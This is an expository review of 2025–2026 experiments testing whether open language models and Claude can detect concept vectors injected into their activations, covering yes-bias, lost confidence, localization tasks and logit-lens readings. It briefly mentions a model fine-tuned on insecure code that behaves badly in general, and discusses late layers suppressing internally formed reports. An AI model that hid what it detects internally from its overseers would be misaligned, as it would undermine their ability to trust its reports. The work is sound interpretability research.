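In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues measured the logits of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's 32-layer chat-trained model. They found that an injection shifts the logits towards "yes" by the same amount on the detection question and on unrelated factual questions. They also gave the model two tasks in which a general push towards "yes" doesn't help. It did well on both, but only when they injected at early layers.

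### The yes-or-no test

Hahami and colleagues prompted the model with Lindsey's story about a researcher who can inject thoughts, but in their version the researcher may or may not inject one at a particular sentence, such as "The dog barks loudly." The model had to answer YES or NO, and they recorded the logits of the two answers at the first token of the reply. They tested ten concepts, from trumpets to betrayal, at eight layers and five strengths, which took 4,000 forward passes (single runs of a text through the model).

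At layer 0, the first layer, and strength 5, the highest, the model appeared to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. This figure is adjusted for the model's baseline without an injection, where logit(YES) − logit(NO) averaged −3.96, so a move towards YES can count as a detection even if NO remains more probable. The injection raised the difference by about 3.2 on average, to roughly −0.76. That corresponds to YES's share of the two answers' combined probability rising from about 2% to about 32%. Some trials may have crossed over to YES, but on average NO remained more probable.

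To check for a yes-bias, Hahami and colleagues made the same injections while asking control questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", in place of the detection question. At layer 0 and strength 5, the shifts for the two kinds of question were 3.19 and 3.22 logits. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts had a correlation of 0.999. They were also nearly equal in size, with an average difference of about −0.01 logits, so a general push towards yes accounts for the whole apparent effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports the same correlation for the same model, layers and strengths, so it adds little independent support.

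Godet had already seen this pattern in Mistral 22B and in smaller Qwen and Llama models. In *Introspection or confusion?* he added an "all caps" vector at the last token of a short prompt and raised its strength step by step. At a strength of about 6, Mistral 22B answered "yes" to the detection question and "no" to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" The logits for both questions had moved similarly towards "yes", but only those for the detection question had passed the point where the answer changes.

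Larger models may behave differently. A reader of Godet's post repeated his test on Gemma 2 27B, using vectors made in Lindsey's way. For some concepts, the answers to the detection and control questions shifted together. But with the vector for "logic" at strength 2, the answer to the detection question shifted towards "yes" while the answer to the control question stayed below its baseline. The reader showed selected examples and no averages, so it is hard to know how common this difference is.

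The Llama result also can't distinguish a yes-bias from lost confidence, because all the control questions had the answer "no".

### The first version of the paper

The first version of the paper, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, was more favourable to the original test, reporting a 20% success rate for Llama 8B. Hahami, Jain and Sinha let the model write full replies and graded them with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. They tried 48 settings, varying the layer, the strength, the way of building the vector and whether the injection covered only the reply. For each setting, they tested ten concepts, with one reply per concept generated at temperature 0. If the 20% describes a single setting, it means two successful replies out of ten.

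The revision measures logits instead of grading replies, and it attributes apparent success on yes-or-no questions to a general push towards "yes". That push alone doesn't fully explain the earlier 20%, because a successful reply also had to name the concept. But it could explain the "yes", and the vector also tends to make the model talk about the concept, which could explain the name.

The revision also has a better test of whether the model can judge an injection's strength. In the first version, the model had to call an injection weak (1–5), moderate (5–10), strong (10–15) or very strong (15 or more). The strengths tested were 4, 9 and 16, so "strong" was never the right answer. A model that always said "weak" would have been right on a third of the trials, which is more than the quarter that four categories suggest as the chance level.

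### Tasks that a uniform push cannot solve

In the first of the two new tasks, the model has to locate the injection. In *Introspection via localization*, Godet (2025) showed models five numbered sentences, added a concept vector to the tokens of one of them, and started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so that the next token was the model's answer. Godet's post appeared on 28 December 2025, and the revised Llama paper uses nearly the same prompt with ten sentences.

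A bias towards "yes" can't affect this answer, because the "yes" is already in the text. A push that raises every number's logit by the same amount can't affect it either, because the logits stay in the same order.

A model might still answer with some numbers more often than others. To control for this, Hahami and colleagues keep the ten sentences fixed and inject into each in turn. A model that always answers "3" is then right in one trial out of ten, and a vector that promotes "3" wherever they add it does no better. Llama 8B identified the right sentence in up to 88% of trials, compared with 10% by chance.

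In the second task, two sentences receive the same concept vector at different strengths, for instance 7 and 3, and the model has to identify which injection is stronger. Each pair of sentences appears twice, with the strengths swapped the second time. If the model favours one sentence because of its position or wording, it gives the same answer both times and is right once. Llama 8B reached up to 83% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Detecting an injection doesn't help here, because both sentences contain one, so the model's answer has to depend on how large the disturbance is.

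Both figures come from the best settings. When Hahami, Sinha and Jain later averaged over all the layers and strengths in their own test, the same model located only 16.8% of injections, although it located all of them at its best setting. On strength comparison it averaged 44.1%, below the 50% that a model ignoring the injections would score by design. At some settings it must have tended to choose the weaker injection, so its answers there were usually wrong but still depended on its activations.

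The localization prompt also gives the model no way to say that it detects nothing. When Zou and colleagues included that option in their test, Llama 8B still often reported injections that had not happened. Its accuracy on injected trials ranged from 72% when the labels were digits in order to 27% when they were number words in shuffled order. If the model could reliably detect where the injection was, its accuracy should not depend so much on the labels.

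### Why only early injections work

Llama's success rate on both tasks fell to chance once the injections moved beyond the early layers. This is partly because the vector alters the tokens of one sentence while the model answers at the last token of the prompt, and only attention carries information between tokens. An injection can therefore affect the answer only through attention heads in later layers. The final layer has no attention heads after it, so a transformer could not locate an injection there.

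This doesn't explain why success ends so much earlier. Hahami and colleagues suggest that attention has to bring the signal to the last token in time for the middle layers to turn it into a decision. They add that later layers partly cancel the disturbance, so the residual stream recovers. Recovery alone would favour late injections, because fewer layers remain to cancel them, so their account depends on attention copying the signal to the last token before the activations at the sentence's own tokens recover.

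Zou and colleagues found attention heads that fit the first part of this account. In the same Llama model, one head in layer 17 did the most to select the position the model reported. An injection above that layer comes too late to affect this head.

A simpler explanation is that the early injections were larger relative to the activations. Hahami and colleagues add a vector of fixed length at every layer, but the vectors in the residual stream usually grow as each layer adds to them, so the same injection can disturb layer 0 much more than layer 20. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scaling each injection to the typical length of the activations at its layer. It tests OLMo 3 32B, an open model, on nine sentences. With an injection four times as long as a typical activation, the model named the right sentence in 89.6%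 of trials at layer 0 but only 37.7% at layer 6. Early layers therefore had an advantage even at the same relative size, though a vector that long largely swamps the sentence's own content.

Opus 4.1, by contrast, did best with injections about two thirds of the way through the model. Godet suggests that large models may differ from small ones, or that reporting an injection may differ from locating one when the prompt already contains the answer "yes". The timing of the injection may also matter. Lindsey's vector stays active throughout the reply, so it acts directly on the tokens where the model answers, without attention having to carry it there from an earlier sentence.

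### Finding whatever stands out

The text stays the same while the injection moves, so a model can score above chance only if its answer depends on its altered activations. Godet considers this enough to show introspection. But the model could simply be choosing whatever stands out, as it could in the task by Zou and colleagues.

Readers tested this idea in the comments on his post. One of them kept the injections but changed the question, using five sentences and Qwen 2.5 14B. Choosing among the five at random would be right 20% of the time.

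| Question | Model chose the injected sentence |
|---|---|
| Which has the injected thought? | 89.2% |
| Which is most abstract? | 90.0% |
| Which stands out? | 80.4% |
| Which do you prefer? | 4.6% |
| Which is most concrete? | 1.0% |

Godet built his vectors from pairs of specific and general words, such as "dog" and "animal", so an injection may have made a sentence seem more abstract. The model could then have answered the question about injected thoughts by picking the most abstract sentence. The last two rows show that the injection doesn't make the model pick the injected sentence for every question. Godet replied that the results confirmed some introspective awareness, because it makes sense for an injected thought to seem more abstract or to stand out.

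Another reader altered sentences instead of injecting a vector. In 100% of trials, the same Qwen model said that a sentence with typos contained the injected thought. It said the same of a sentence in French in 87% of trials. The reader then injected a vector into one sentence and put typos in another. The model chose the sentence with typos 94% of the time and the injected one 6%, and a warning that one sentence might be a decoy barely changed this. When the decoy was in French instead, the model chose the injected sentence 60% of the time.

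These experiments are informal, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model recognises an injection as such. They fit a model that responds to whatever is most unusual, whether the text or an intervention causes it. Zou and colleagues found that putting the concept word itself at a candidate position, without an injection, did not lead their models to report that position. This is a weaker test, because an ordinary word among other unrelated words may not stand out the way a misspelt sentence does.

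In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether "unusual" might simply mean improbable. They gave models prompts containing the same sentence twice and disturbed one copy, either by setting some activations to zero at random or by adding random noise. They then checked whether the model gave that copy a lower probability. When they disturbed the second copy, most models gave it a higher probability than they gave the undisturbed version, so the models can't be locating the disturbance just by looking for the less probable sentence. The researchers speculate that the models may track how far the activations lie from what is normal for that layer and token. That would still be anomaly detection, but in the activations rather than the wording.

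Rubin and colleagues asked how much access to its own computation a model needs for this task. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to find the injected sentence from the last token's activations. They compared the probe with the model's answers at several stages of training, injecting at layer 0 and reading the activations at layer 24.

| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
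|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could thus easily read the location from the activations long before the model could report it. Its accuracy was 37.2% before training, when the weights were still random, compared with about 11% when the researchers shuffled the labels. In a separate experiment on three untrained networks, with no question in the prompt, a probe could still locate strong injections better than chance 256 tokens after the list of sentences. The architecture alone spreads traces of a disturbance to later tokens, so training only has to teach the model to turn such a trace into a number. Rubin and colleagues caution that the model may not use the same trace as the probe. A model that can report the location of an injection can't necessarily inspect its own reasoning more generally.

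Their base model also learned to report the injection's location without any post-training, whereas Lindsey's base models failed the original test. The location task may be much easier, because the model is told there was an injection and only has to name the sentence. In the original test, the model had to say for itself that there was an injection and what it was about.

Whether locating a disturbance counts as introspection depends partly on which observer the model is compared with. Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The models pass when compared with an observer who sees only the prompt, since that observer can't beat chance at finding the sentence. But an observer who can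 read the activations and has already trained a linear probe does better than OLMo's own answers, using very little computation per trial.

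## Fourteen open models: lost confidence instead of detection

The Llama study could not distinguish a yes-bias from lost confidence. Agastya Sridharan tried to separate the two in fourteen open models in *Introspection or entropy*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong as agastya in June 2026. Sridharan studies computer science and philosophy at Harvard. His code is public, but the work has not been peer reviewed. He concludes that an injection mostly makes a model less confident in the answer it would otherwise have given, so a model that normally answers "no" shifts towards "yes" without detecting anything.

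### Repeating the original experiment

The models come from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and range from about one billion to 235 billion parameters. Sridharan made vectors for 50 nouns and injected each one at seven depths, from 14% of the way through the model to the last layer, and at five strengths, from 3.5 to 6. That makes 1,750 combinations per model.

He first let the models write free replies, as Lindsey had, and counted a success when a model claimed to detect a thought and then named the right concept. Some models sometimes did both. He accepts that such reports can be accurate and can depend on the injected state, but he disputes the cause of the effect. In a later comment he added that large open models have roughly the same false positive rate as Opus 4.1.

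For each model, he also reports the rates of "yes" answers and correctly named concepts separately, with and without an injection. This avoids the uneven standard in Lindsey's net score.

### Detection shift minus factual shift

For his main tests, Sridharan asked for a one-word answer and recorded the logits of YES and NO at the first token of the reply. The detection question was "Did you detect an injected thought?" The factual questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", had the answer "no", and he asked them under the same injections. Writing m(q) for logit(YES) − logit(NO) on question q, the effect of an injection is

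Δ(q) = m(q) with the injection − m(q) without it

and his introspection score is

S = Δ(detection question) − Δ(factual questions)

A model that detected injections should have a clearly positive score, because injecting a vector for "oceans" should not change its answer about the shape of the Earth.

Over all fourteen models the mean score was +0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to +0.163. The median was −0.032. But individual models had large scores in both directions:

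| Model | Introspection score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-1.7B | +4.14 |
| Llama-3B | +3.27 |
| OLMo-7B | −2.79 |
| Qwen-32B | −2.83 |

A score of +4.14 means that the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by a factor about 60 times larger on the detection question than on the factual ones. Individual models can therefore score far from zero even when the mean is near zero.

The interval is also surprisingly narrow for models whose scores differ this much. If the fourteen models were a random sample of open models, the four scores above would be enough to make the interval extend at least about one logit on each side. The published interval is about as wide as it would be if all 700 pairs of model and concept were treated as independent observations. It may describe the average of these fourteen models well, but it gives little idea of how a fifteenth would score.

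Sridharan based this design on the Llama study by Hahami and colleagues, where the shifts on the two kinds of question were almost identical. He found strong correlations in many of his models too, but weaker ones in Qwen-1.7B, Qwen-32B, Qwen-235B and OLMo-7B. Three of those four also have extreme scores, so a uniform push towards "yes" can't fully explain them.

### Why logits and answer rates disagree

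Lindsey himself had named lower confidence as a possible explanation, along with a bias towards "yes". He thought his control questions checked for both, but Sridharan objects that Lindsey only counted answers.

Suppose that m for "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −10 and an injection raises it to −5. Counting only the two answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so it rises from about 0.005% to 0.7%. The odds of "yes" grow almost 150-fold, yet a researcher who collects 50 replies has a 71% chance of seeing no "yes". For a question that starts at −2.5, the same five-logit increase would raise the probability of "yes" from about 8% to 92%. Counts of answers and differences in probability therefore both depend heavily on where a question starts.

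The logit difference has its own weakness because it ignores every token except "yes" and "no". Godet argues in *Introspection or confusion?* that it stays meaningful even when neither is among the likeliest tokens and the model produces garbage. The difference can still be measured then, but a value near zero is a poor guide to what the model would have answered, and Lindsey's judge would have failed such a reply as incoherent. Logits are better for detecting a shift that doesn't show in the answers, but the answers are a better test of whether that shift matters.

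### Shrinking towards uncertainty

To find out why the shifts varied so much, Sridharan plotted each question's average shift against its logit difference before the injection. Questions that began with a firm "no" moved furthest towards "yes", and questions that began closer to zero moved less. A simple version of this pattern is an injection that removes a fixed fraction c of the gap:

m after = (1 − c) · m before, so Δ = −c · m before

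If c were 0.4, for example, a question at −10 would move up by 4 and a question at −2 by only 0.8. A question at +10 would move down by 4, whereas a yes-bias would push it up.

Sridharan therefore reversed the questions. He replaced the factual questions with ones whose answer is "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question with "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A model that noticed the injection should move towards "no" on the second question, and further than it moves on the factual ones. Averaged over concepts, depths and strengths, the models disagreed:

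| Model | "Was this a control trial?" | Factual questions with the answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-235B | Towards "no" | Towards "no" |
| Qwen-14B | Strongly towards "yes" | Towards "no" |
| Mistral-123B | Towards "no" | Towards "yes" |
| Gemma-1B | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" |

Lost confidence could explain why Qwen-235B's factual answers moved towards "no", and also its answer to the control-trial question, which looks like detection on its own. Factual answers in Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B also moved strongly towards "no", which a yes-bias can't explain.

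Gemma-1B does look like it has a yes-bias. Mistral-123B is the hardest case for Sridharan, because its answers shifted as one would expect if it had detected the injection and had a slight general bias towards "yes". Injection made Qwen-14B more inclined to claim that there had been none, the opposite of what detection would produce.

Sridharan is unsure why the models differ. His best guess is that a general loss of confidence combines with effects of the particular prompt. A question about control trials may confuse some models even before an injection, so that they don't start from a firm "yes". When he plotted individual questions by their starting difference, most of the irregularities disappeared, and large differences, whether positive or negative, tended to shrink.

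Shrinking a negative difference can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, but it can't make "yes" more probable than "no". At temperature 1, the model could still answer "yes" up to 50% of the time, so lost confidence could account for Opus 4.1's 20%. At temperature 0, a model that had only lost confidence would still answer "no". But in Lindsey's hand-picked transcripts, which he generated at temperature 0, the model does report injected thoughts, so something besides shrinking must have made "yes" more probable than "no". That could be random variation around the smaller gap, which Godet's version of the explanation allows for, or detection.

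It is also unclear why an injection would shrink the gap. Sridharan suggests that the altered activations may lie outside the range that later layers normally handle, or that the vector raises the logits of concept-related words and disrupts the others. He tested only yes-or-no questions, but if injections generally reduce confidence, multiple-choice answers and ordinary factual completions should also become less certain.

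### Unequal starting points

If injections do shrink gaps, subtracting one shift from another is a fair comparison only when the detection and factual questions start from similar logit differences. Qwen-32B's were far apart, averaging −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual questions without an injection. The injections raised these averages by 0.72 and 3.55, and subtracting the second shift from the first gives the score of −2.83.

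| Qwen-32B | Detection question | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2.4 to −1.7 | −8.9 to −5.4 |
| Share of the gap that disappeared | 30% | 40% |
| Probability of "yes" at these averages | 8% to 16% | 0.01% to 0.5% |

The detection question looks far less sensitive to injection than the factual questions when the effect is measured by subtracting logits, only somewhat less sensitive when it is measured as a share of the gap, and much more sensitive when it is measured in percentage points. Someone who reported only probabilities might have presented the same data as a sign of introspection.

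If the detection question had also lost 40% of its gap, the score would still have been about −2.6, so the starting points could account for nearly all of this model's negative score. Shrinking alone also produces a positive score when the detection question starts further below zero than the factual ones, so Qwen-1.7B's +4.14 isn't good evidence of detection without its baselines.

A fairer test would compare the detection question with unrelated questions that the model is equally unsure about. Another would fit a line through the factual questions and check whether the detection question lies above it. Sridharan's plots come close to the second test, and he finds that the starting difference largely predicts the shift. A smaller effect specific to detection could also exist.

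### Asking about the wrong concept

Even a model that loses confidence under injection might know which concept caused it. To test for this, Sridharan named a concept in the question. He told the model that there might be an injected thought about the word "oceans", then asked whether it had noticed one about oceans. On some trials he injected "oceans", and on others a very different concept, such as "masquerades". For each of the 50 concepts he used the five whose vectors pointed in the most dissimilar directions, and calculated

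mismatch gap = Δ(matching concept) − Δ(different concept)

No model had a statistically significant gap. In most models, the number of concepts out of 50 with a positive gap was also close to chance.

This result doesn't depend on unequal starting points, because the question is the same in both conditions. It is therefore stronger evidence than the introspection score, but against the narrower claim that the model recognizes the concept. The model may still have detected an injection, because a model that detected a disturbance without identifying its content would also have no gap. Lederman and Mahowald argue that large open models detect injections in this way.

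The question's wording may also have hidden a real ability to recognise the injected concept. Lindsey proposes that a model detects what is unexpected in its context. If so, a question that mentions oceans twice makes ocean-related activations less surprising, and a vector for "oceans" might stand out less than one for "masquerades". This would lower the shift for the matching concept and make a gap harder to find.

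Sridharan takes the missing gap as evidence that the models fail two of Lindsey's criteria, metacognitive representation and internality. The conclusion about metacognitive representation is reasonable if the representation has to include the concept. But the evidence doesn't show that the models fail internality, at least in Lindsey's sense, which requires only that the model does not infer its state from text it has already written. Sridharan measures the first token of the reply, when the model hasn't written anything yet.

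He explains the original effect in two steps. Lost confidence occasionally turns a "no" into a "yes", and the still-active vector then makes the model name the concept. He calls the second step concept leakage. Together, these steps can produce full successes in Lindsey's experiment without any detection, but the yes-or-no tests only examine the first step.

### Averaging over every setting

Lindsey claimed an effect in Opus 4.1 only around one depth and within a narrow range of strengths. Sridharan's scores average 35 combinations of depth and strength, including injections at the last layer, after which no layers remain to detect them. If injection shifted a model's answer to the detection question 3 logits more than its answers to factual questions at one depth and two strengths, and shifted them equally at every other combination, the average score would be 3 × 2/35, or about 0.17, which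 is hard to distinguish from zero.

Depth clearly matters in his Qwen models. In Qwen-8B, the correlation between detection shifts and factual shifts rose from 0.40 at 14% of the model's depth to 0.996 near the end. The score was best at 28% depth in Qwen-8B and 55% in Qwen-14B. Scores fell as the injections became stronger, from −0.29 at strength 3.5 to −0.84 at strength 6 in Qwen-8B, so weaker injections than any he tried might have been more favourable to detection.

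For comparison, Macar and colleagues chose the single layer and strength at which Gemma 3 27B performed best and used that setting for most of their experiments. In *Introspection via localization*, Godet found that the same model could pick out which of five sentences had received the injection 98% of the time at layer 18 of 62, though in a run of only 50 predictions. It succeeded only in the early layers, so an average over all depths would have made this ability look much weaker. Lost confidence can't explain the result, because a model that had merely become unsure would pick the right sentence about 20% of the time.

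Choosing the best setting after seeing the results can overstate detection, because the best score may be partly luck. Sridharan could have used 25 of his 50 concepts to choose a depth and strength for each model, and the other 25 to measure the score at that setting. His averages show that injections often shift answers to unrelated questions, so a "yes" is weak evidence without a control at the same setting, but they don't rule out detection at some settings.

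### The injection stayed on

A reader pointed out that Sridharan's conclusion seemed to conflict with Vogel's earlier results on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Sridharan replied that he had tested many more models and concepts, and had measured logits, while Vogel reported probabilities. He also acknowledged that detection shifts exceed factual shifts in some models.

One of the researchers behind the fuller study of that model, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), then objected to the design itself. Having checked Sridharan's code, they noted that it keeps adding the vector at every later position, including while the model answers. In their own experiments, they inject only during an earlier part of the conversation and stop before the model reads the question. The objection has two parts:

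- An active vector adds a lot of noise to the residual stream, which could be the source of the lost confidence that Sridharan measured.
- An active vector also makes the concept word more likely, so his design can't distinguish naming the concept through introspection from naming it because of the vector.

Both are fair limits on how far his results extend. The second applies only to the free replies, because his yes-or-no tests end at the first token and don't require the model to name anything. For those tests, the vector only had to be active while the model read the question and chose its first word, which it was.

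But Lindsey's standard trial also keeps the injection on throughout the reply. The objection is therefore a defence of the design of *Latent Introspection*, but not of the original Claude experiment, which is closer to Sridharan's set-up. If an active vector does cause most of the lost confidence, Sridharan's explanation becomes more relevant to Lindsey's results.

How relevant these results are depends on whether Claude behaves like the open models. Nick Merrill, whose *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026) had failed to reproduce Lindsey's effect, liked Sridharan's explanation but pointed out that none of the fourteen models came from Anthropic, so the results could not show whether Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability that the others lack. Merrill proposed running the mismatch test on Claude, which only someone at Anthropic could do, and Sridharan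 agreed that decisive evidence would have to come from Claude.

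## Qwen 32B: a hidden signal that depends on the prompt

If a constantly active vector causes much of the lost confidence that Sridharan measured, one remedy is to switch it off before asking the question. Theia Vogel did this in December 2025 in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a blog post about Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer programming model. Vogel, who signs later work as Pearson-Vogel, then extended the study with three colleagues at Charles University in Prague. In *Latent Introspection*, they conclude that the model holds information about past injections, but its answers usually don't reveal it.

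### What is left once the injection stops

For attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, every layer computes a key vector and a value vector from each token's residual stream. When the model processes a later token, it computes a query vector q, compares it with each earlier key k_i, and adds up the values v_i according to how well their keys match:

attention output = Σ w_i·v_i, where w_i = softmax(q·k_i / √d)

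Here d is the number of entries in each key. New text never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache, and the experiment relies on it:

1. The model processes a first user message and a fixed reply consisting only of "{ }". Meanwhile the researchers add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42.
2. They remove the vector but keep the cache.
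3. They add a second user message, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?", and start the model's reply with "The answer is".
4. They record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

Any difference from a control run must therefore come from the altered keys and values. The model can't infer the injection from its own output, because it writes nothing while the vector is active.

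However, the keys and values in the cache were computed from cat-like activations and may be much like those the model would have stored if the text had been about cats. The cache holds no record that somebody intervened.

The prompt also says that half the trials are controls, but then states that "A concept has been injected into this message and the next". Control runs contain the same sentence, so it can't create a difference between injection and control runs, but a model that treated it as true would always answer "yes".

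### From 0.3% to 39.9%

Qwen almost always answers "no". Averaged over nine concepts, the probability of "yes" is 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so someone sampling replies would see about one "yes" in 300 injection trials. *Same size, different mind*, a personal blog post, describes such a test on this model, with no successful reports in 216 trials.

In a LessWrong post, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that even a shift this small is informative. They picture the model as many circuits sharing the same weights. Some suppress every claim of introspection, while others might make "yes" more likely only when a concept has been injected, and a small shift would show that these other circuits exist. But a slight general bias towards "yes" would produce the same shift, so the argument needs either a larger effect or good controls.

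Vogel got a larger effect by adding a document to the first message. The document explains how attention gives later tokens access to earlier internal states, tells the model that it is wrong to think it can't introspect, and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the "cat" vector raised the probability of "yes" from 0.757% to 53.1%, and the "bread" vector raised it to 20.2%. In the full study, the document raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% with an injection, and by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%, without one. These averages are not the share of trials in which the model said "yes".

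### A better signal or a lower threshold?

Adding a document that says the model can introspect raised the rate of "yes" answers from 0.2% to 0.8% on control runs and from 0.3% to 39.9% on injection runs. A general bias toward "yes" does not explain this difference, because it should multiply the odds of "yes" by the same factor with and without an injection. The odds rose about fourfold on control runs, and the same factor would raise the injection rate only to 1.2%. In logits, the effect of the injection grew from about 0.4 without the document to 4.4 with it.

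But the document also makes the first message much longer, and the researchers inject the vector at every token of that message. Vogel tested the effect of length by replacing the document with Latin filler text of the same length in tokens. Another version kept the document but falsely told the model that the injection covered only the space between the brackets in its own reply. The last column is the change in logit(yes) − logit(no), calculated from the probabilities that Vogel published.

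| Prompt, "cat" vector | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| Document | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Document, wrong location | 3.30% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Latin filler | 0.020% | 4.20% | 5.4 |

Vogel takes the gap between 4% and 53% as a sign that length alone doesn't explain the improvement. In logits, though, the filler produced as large a shift as the document did. For this vector, the extra text seems to have made the injection more effective, while the document's content seems mainly to have lowered the threshold for "yes" by making that answer more likely before injection. The wrong-location prompt is better evidence that content matters, because it is about as long as the accurate one but produced less than half the shift.

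Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested prompts more systematically, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of document. The choices were no document, the document on AI introspection, the Latin filler, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about growing vegetables on a balcony, and a history of introspection in human psychology. They measured accuracy as the average of P(yes | injection) and P(no | no injection), so a model whose answers didn't depend on the injection would score 50%.

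| What the prompt says about the intervention | No document | AI introspection document | Best other document |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher injects a concept into activations (true) | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| The researcher fine-tuned the weights towards a concept (false) | about 52% | 84% | 61% |
| The researcher makes a concept "more salient" somehow (vague) | 68% | 72–84% | 84% |

The false description worked better than the true one, so the model evidently doesn't need an accurate description of what was done to it, and it probably can't detect what was done. With the vague description, Latin filler helped as much as anything else. The researchers suggest that mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a trained tendency to deny inner states, which vaguer wording avoids.

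The vague prompt also contains an easier question: "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" If an injected concept is still active, "yes" is a correct answer whether or not the model has noticed anything unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The prompts with true and false descriptions are more relevant to Lindsey's claim, since both include a question about whether the model detects an intervention.

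### The same document in larger models

Smaller replications, with three vectors per concept instead of ten, show how much the document's effect depends on the model. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 55% to 88.6% with the document on AI introspection. But it reached 79–94% with any document, so a text about balcony vegetables helped about as much as an account of the model's attention mechanism. Its best result, 96.6%, came from combining the false description with the poetic text.

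Llama 3.3 70B did well without a document (75.2% accuracy) but worse than chance with the document on AI introspection (37.9%). With that document, its probability of answering "yes" was 97% when nothing had been injected. For accuracy to fall to 37.9%, the probability with an injection must have been about 73%. The document lowered the model's threshold for answering "yes" so far that a "yes" could carry little information, and the injection made "yes" less likely.

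The Llama results resemble the lost confidence that Sridharan describes. Injection moved the answers towards the middle in both conditions, raising "yes" by 50.5 points without the document and lowering it from near certainty with the document. But injection hardly changed Llama's answers to unrelated questions, so any loss of confidence visible in the answers is limited to uncertain or unfamiliar questions, or to questions about injection.

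### Control questions with uncertain answers

Vogel's first controls were questions whose answer is clearly "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Under the "cat" injection, the average probability of "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, or roughly 1.6 logits. The injection may therefore have pushed the model toward "yes" whatever the question, but by much less than the 5.0 logits on the detection question.

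The full study adds questions that can reveal a general push more easily. Besides 16 questions with the answer "no" and 8 with the answer "yes", it includes 6 that have no agreed answer ("Does pineapple belong on pizza?") and 4 that the model tends to get wrong ("Do snakes have eyelids?"). With the accurate description of the intervention, the results were:

- Questions with a firm "yes" or "no" moved by less than 0.2 points.
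- Questions without an agreed answer moved by at most 8.0 points.
- Questions the model tends to get wrong moved by up to 25.8 points.
- The detection question moved by up to 39.1 points.

The pizza-type questions are the most useful for testing a uniform yes-bias because their average probability of "yes" starts near 50%. A general push of 4.4 logits would take a question from 50% to almost 99%. Their average shifted by only 8 points, so a bias like the one in Llama 8B can't explain the main result. But an average over six questions could hide shifts in opposite directions, and with several prompts the four confusing questions moved further than the detection question.

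A loss of confidence alone doesn't explain the results in the best conditions either. It can't make "yes" more likely than "no", but an accuracy of 84% requires the probability of "yes" to be at least 68% when there is an injection.

The wider set of controls also led the researchers to drop one of Vogel's early findings. Vogel had reported in the blog post that Qwen could detect a swap with a version of itself fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in general. The probability of "yes" rose from 0.757% to 6.0% on the detection question and hardly changed on control questions whose answer is clearly "no". In the full study, the swap shifted that probability by an average of 11.9 points on questions without an agreed answer, but by only 0.8 on the detection question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues no longer interpret the result as detection.

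They also replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length. Over 16 prompts, the noise raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. This makes it unlikely that any large disturbance would have the same effect. The test isn't conclusive, because a random vector usually disrupts a model's output less than a meaningful one of the same length, as Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*.

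### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

To see where the answer forms, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores as though it had come from the last layer. They counted several forms of "yes" together, including the Chinese word 是.

The injection ends at layer 42, but the probability of "yes" doesn't begin to rise until about layer 48. The gap between injection and control runs is widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approaches 100% after an injection. That probability drops sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in two larger models.

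vgel and colleagues infer that the 20% Lindsey measured from Claude's replies may be a lower bound on what the model detects internally. That may be so, but there are reasons for caution. In Vogel's earlier plots, one of the two rises in "yes" also appeared, more weakly, when nothing had been injected, and the last two layers suppressed "yes" in every condition. Those layers may therefore be correcting a tendency to say "yes" too readily, as well as hiding accurate reports. Vogel also warns that the logit lens can mislead, since the model never uses its middle layers to choose a word directly.

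Pearson-Vogel and colleagues propose three possible causes of the late drop but don't test them. Post-training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, the model may have learned from its original training text that AI assistants lack such abilities, or it may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar.

### Choosing from nine concepts

A general bias towards "yes" wouldn't help the model identify which concept the researchers had injected. Qwen was poor at naming the concept freely. When Vogel started its reply with an unfinished sentence saying that the injected thought "seems to be", the probability of "cat" peaked at about 0.5% in the logit lens. The injection mostly raised the probability of words from the prompt, such as "inject" and "thought".

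The later study therefore offers a numbered list of nine concepts and a "no injection" option, in shuffled order, and reads the scores of the digits at an intermediate layer. The researchers discard the "no injection" score and calculate the mutual information between the injected concept i and the chosen concept j:

I = Σ P(i,j) · log₂[ P(i,j) / (P(i)·P(j)) ]

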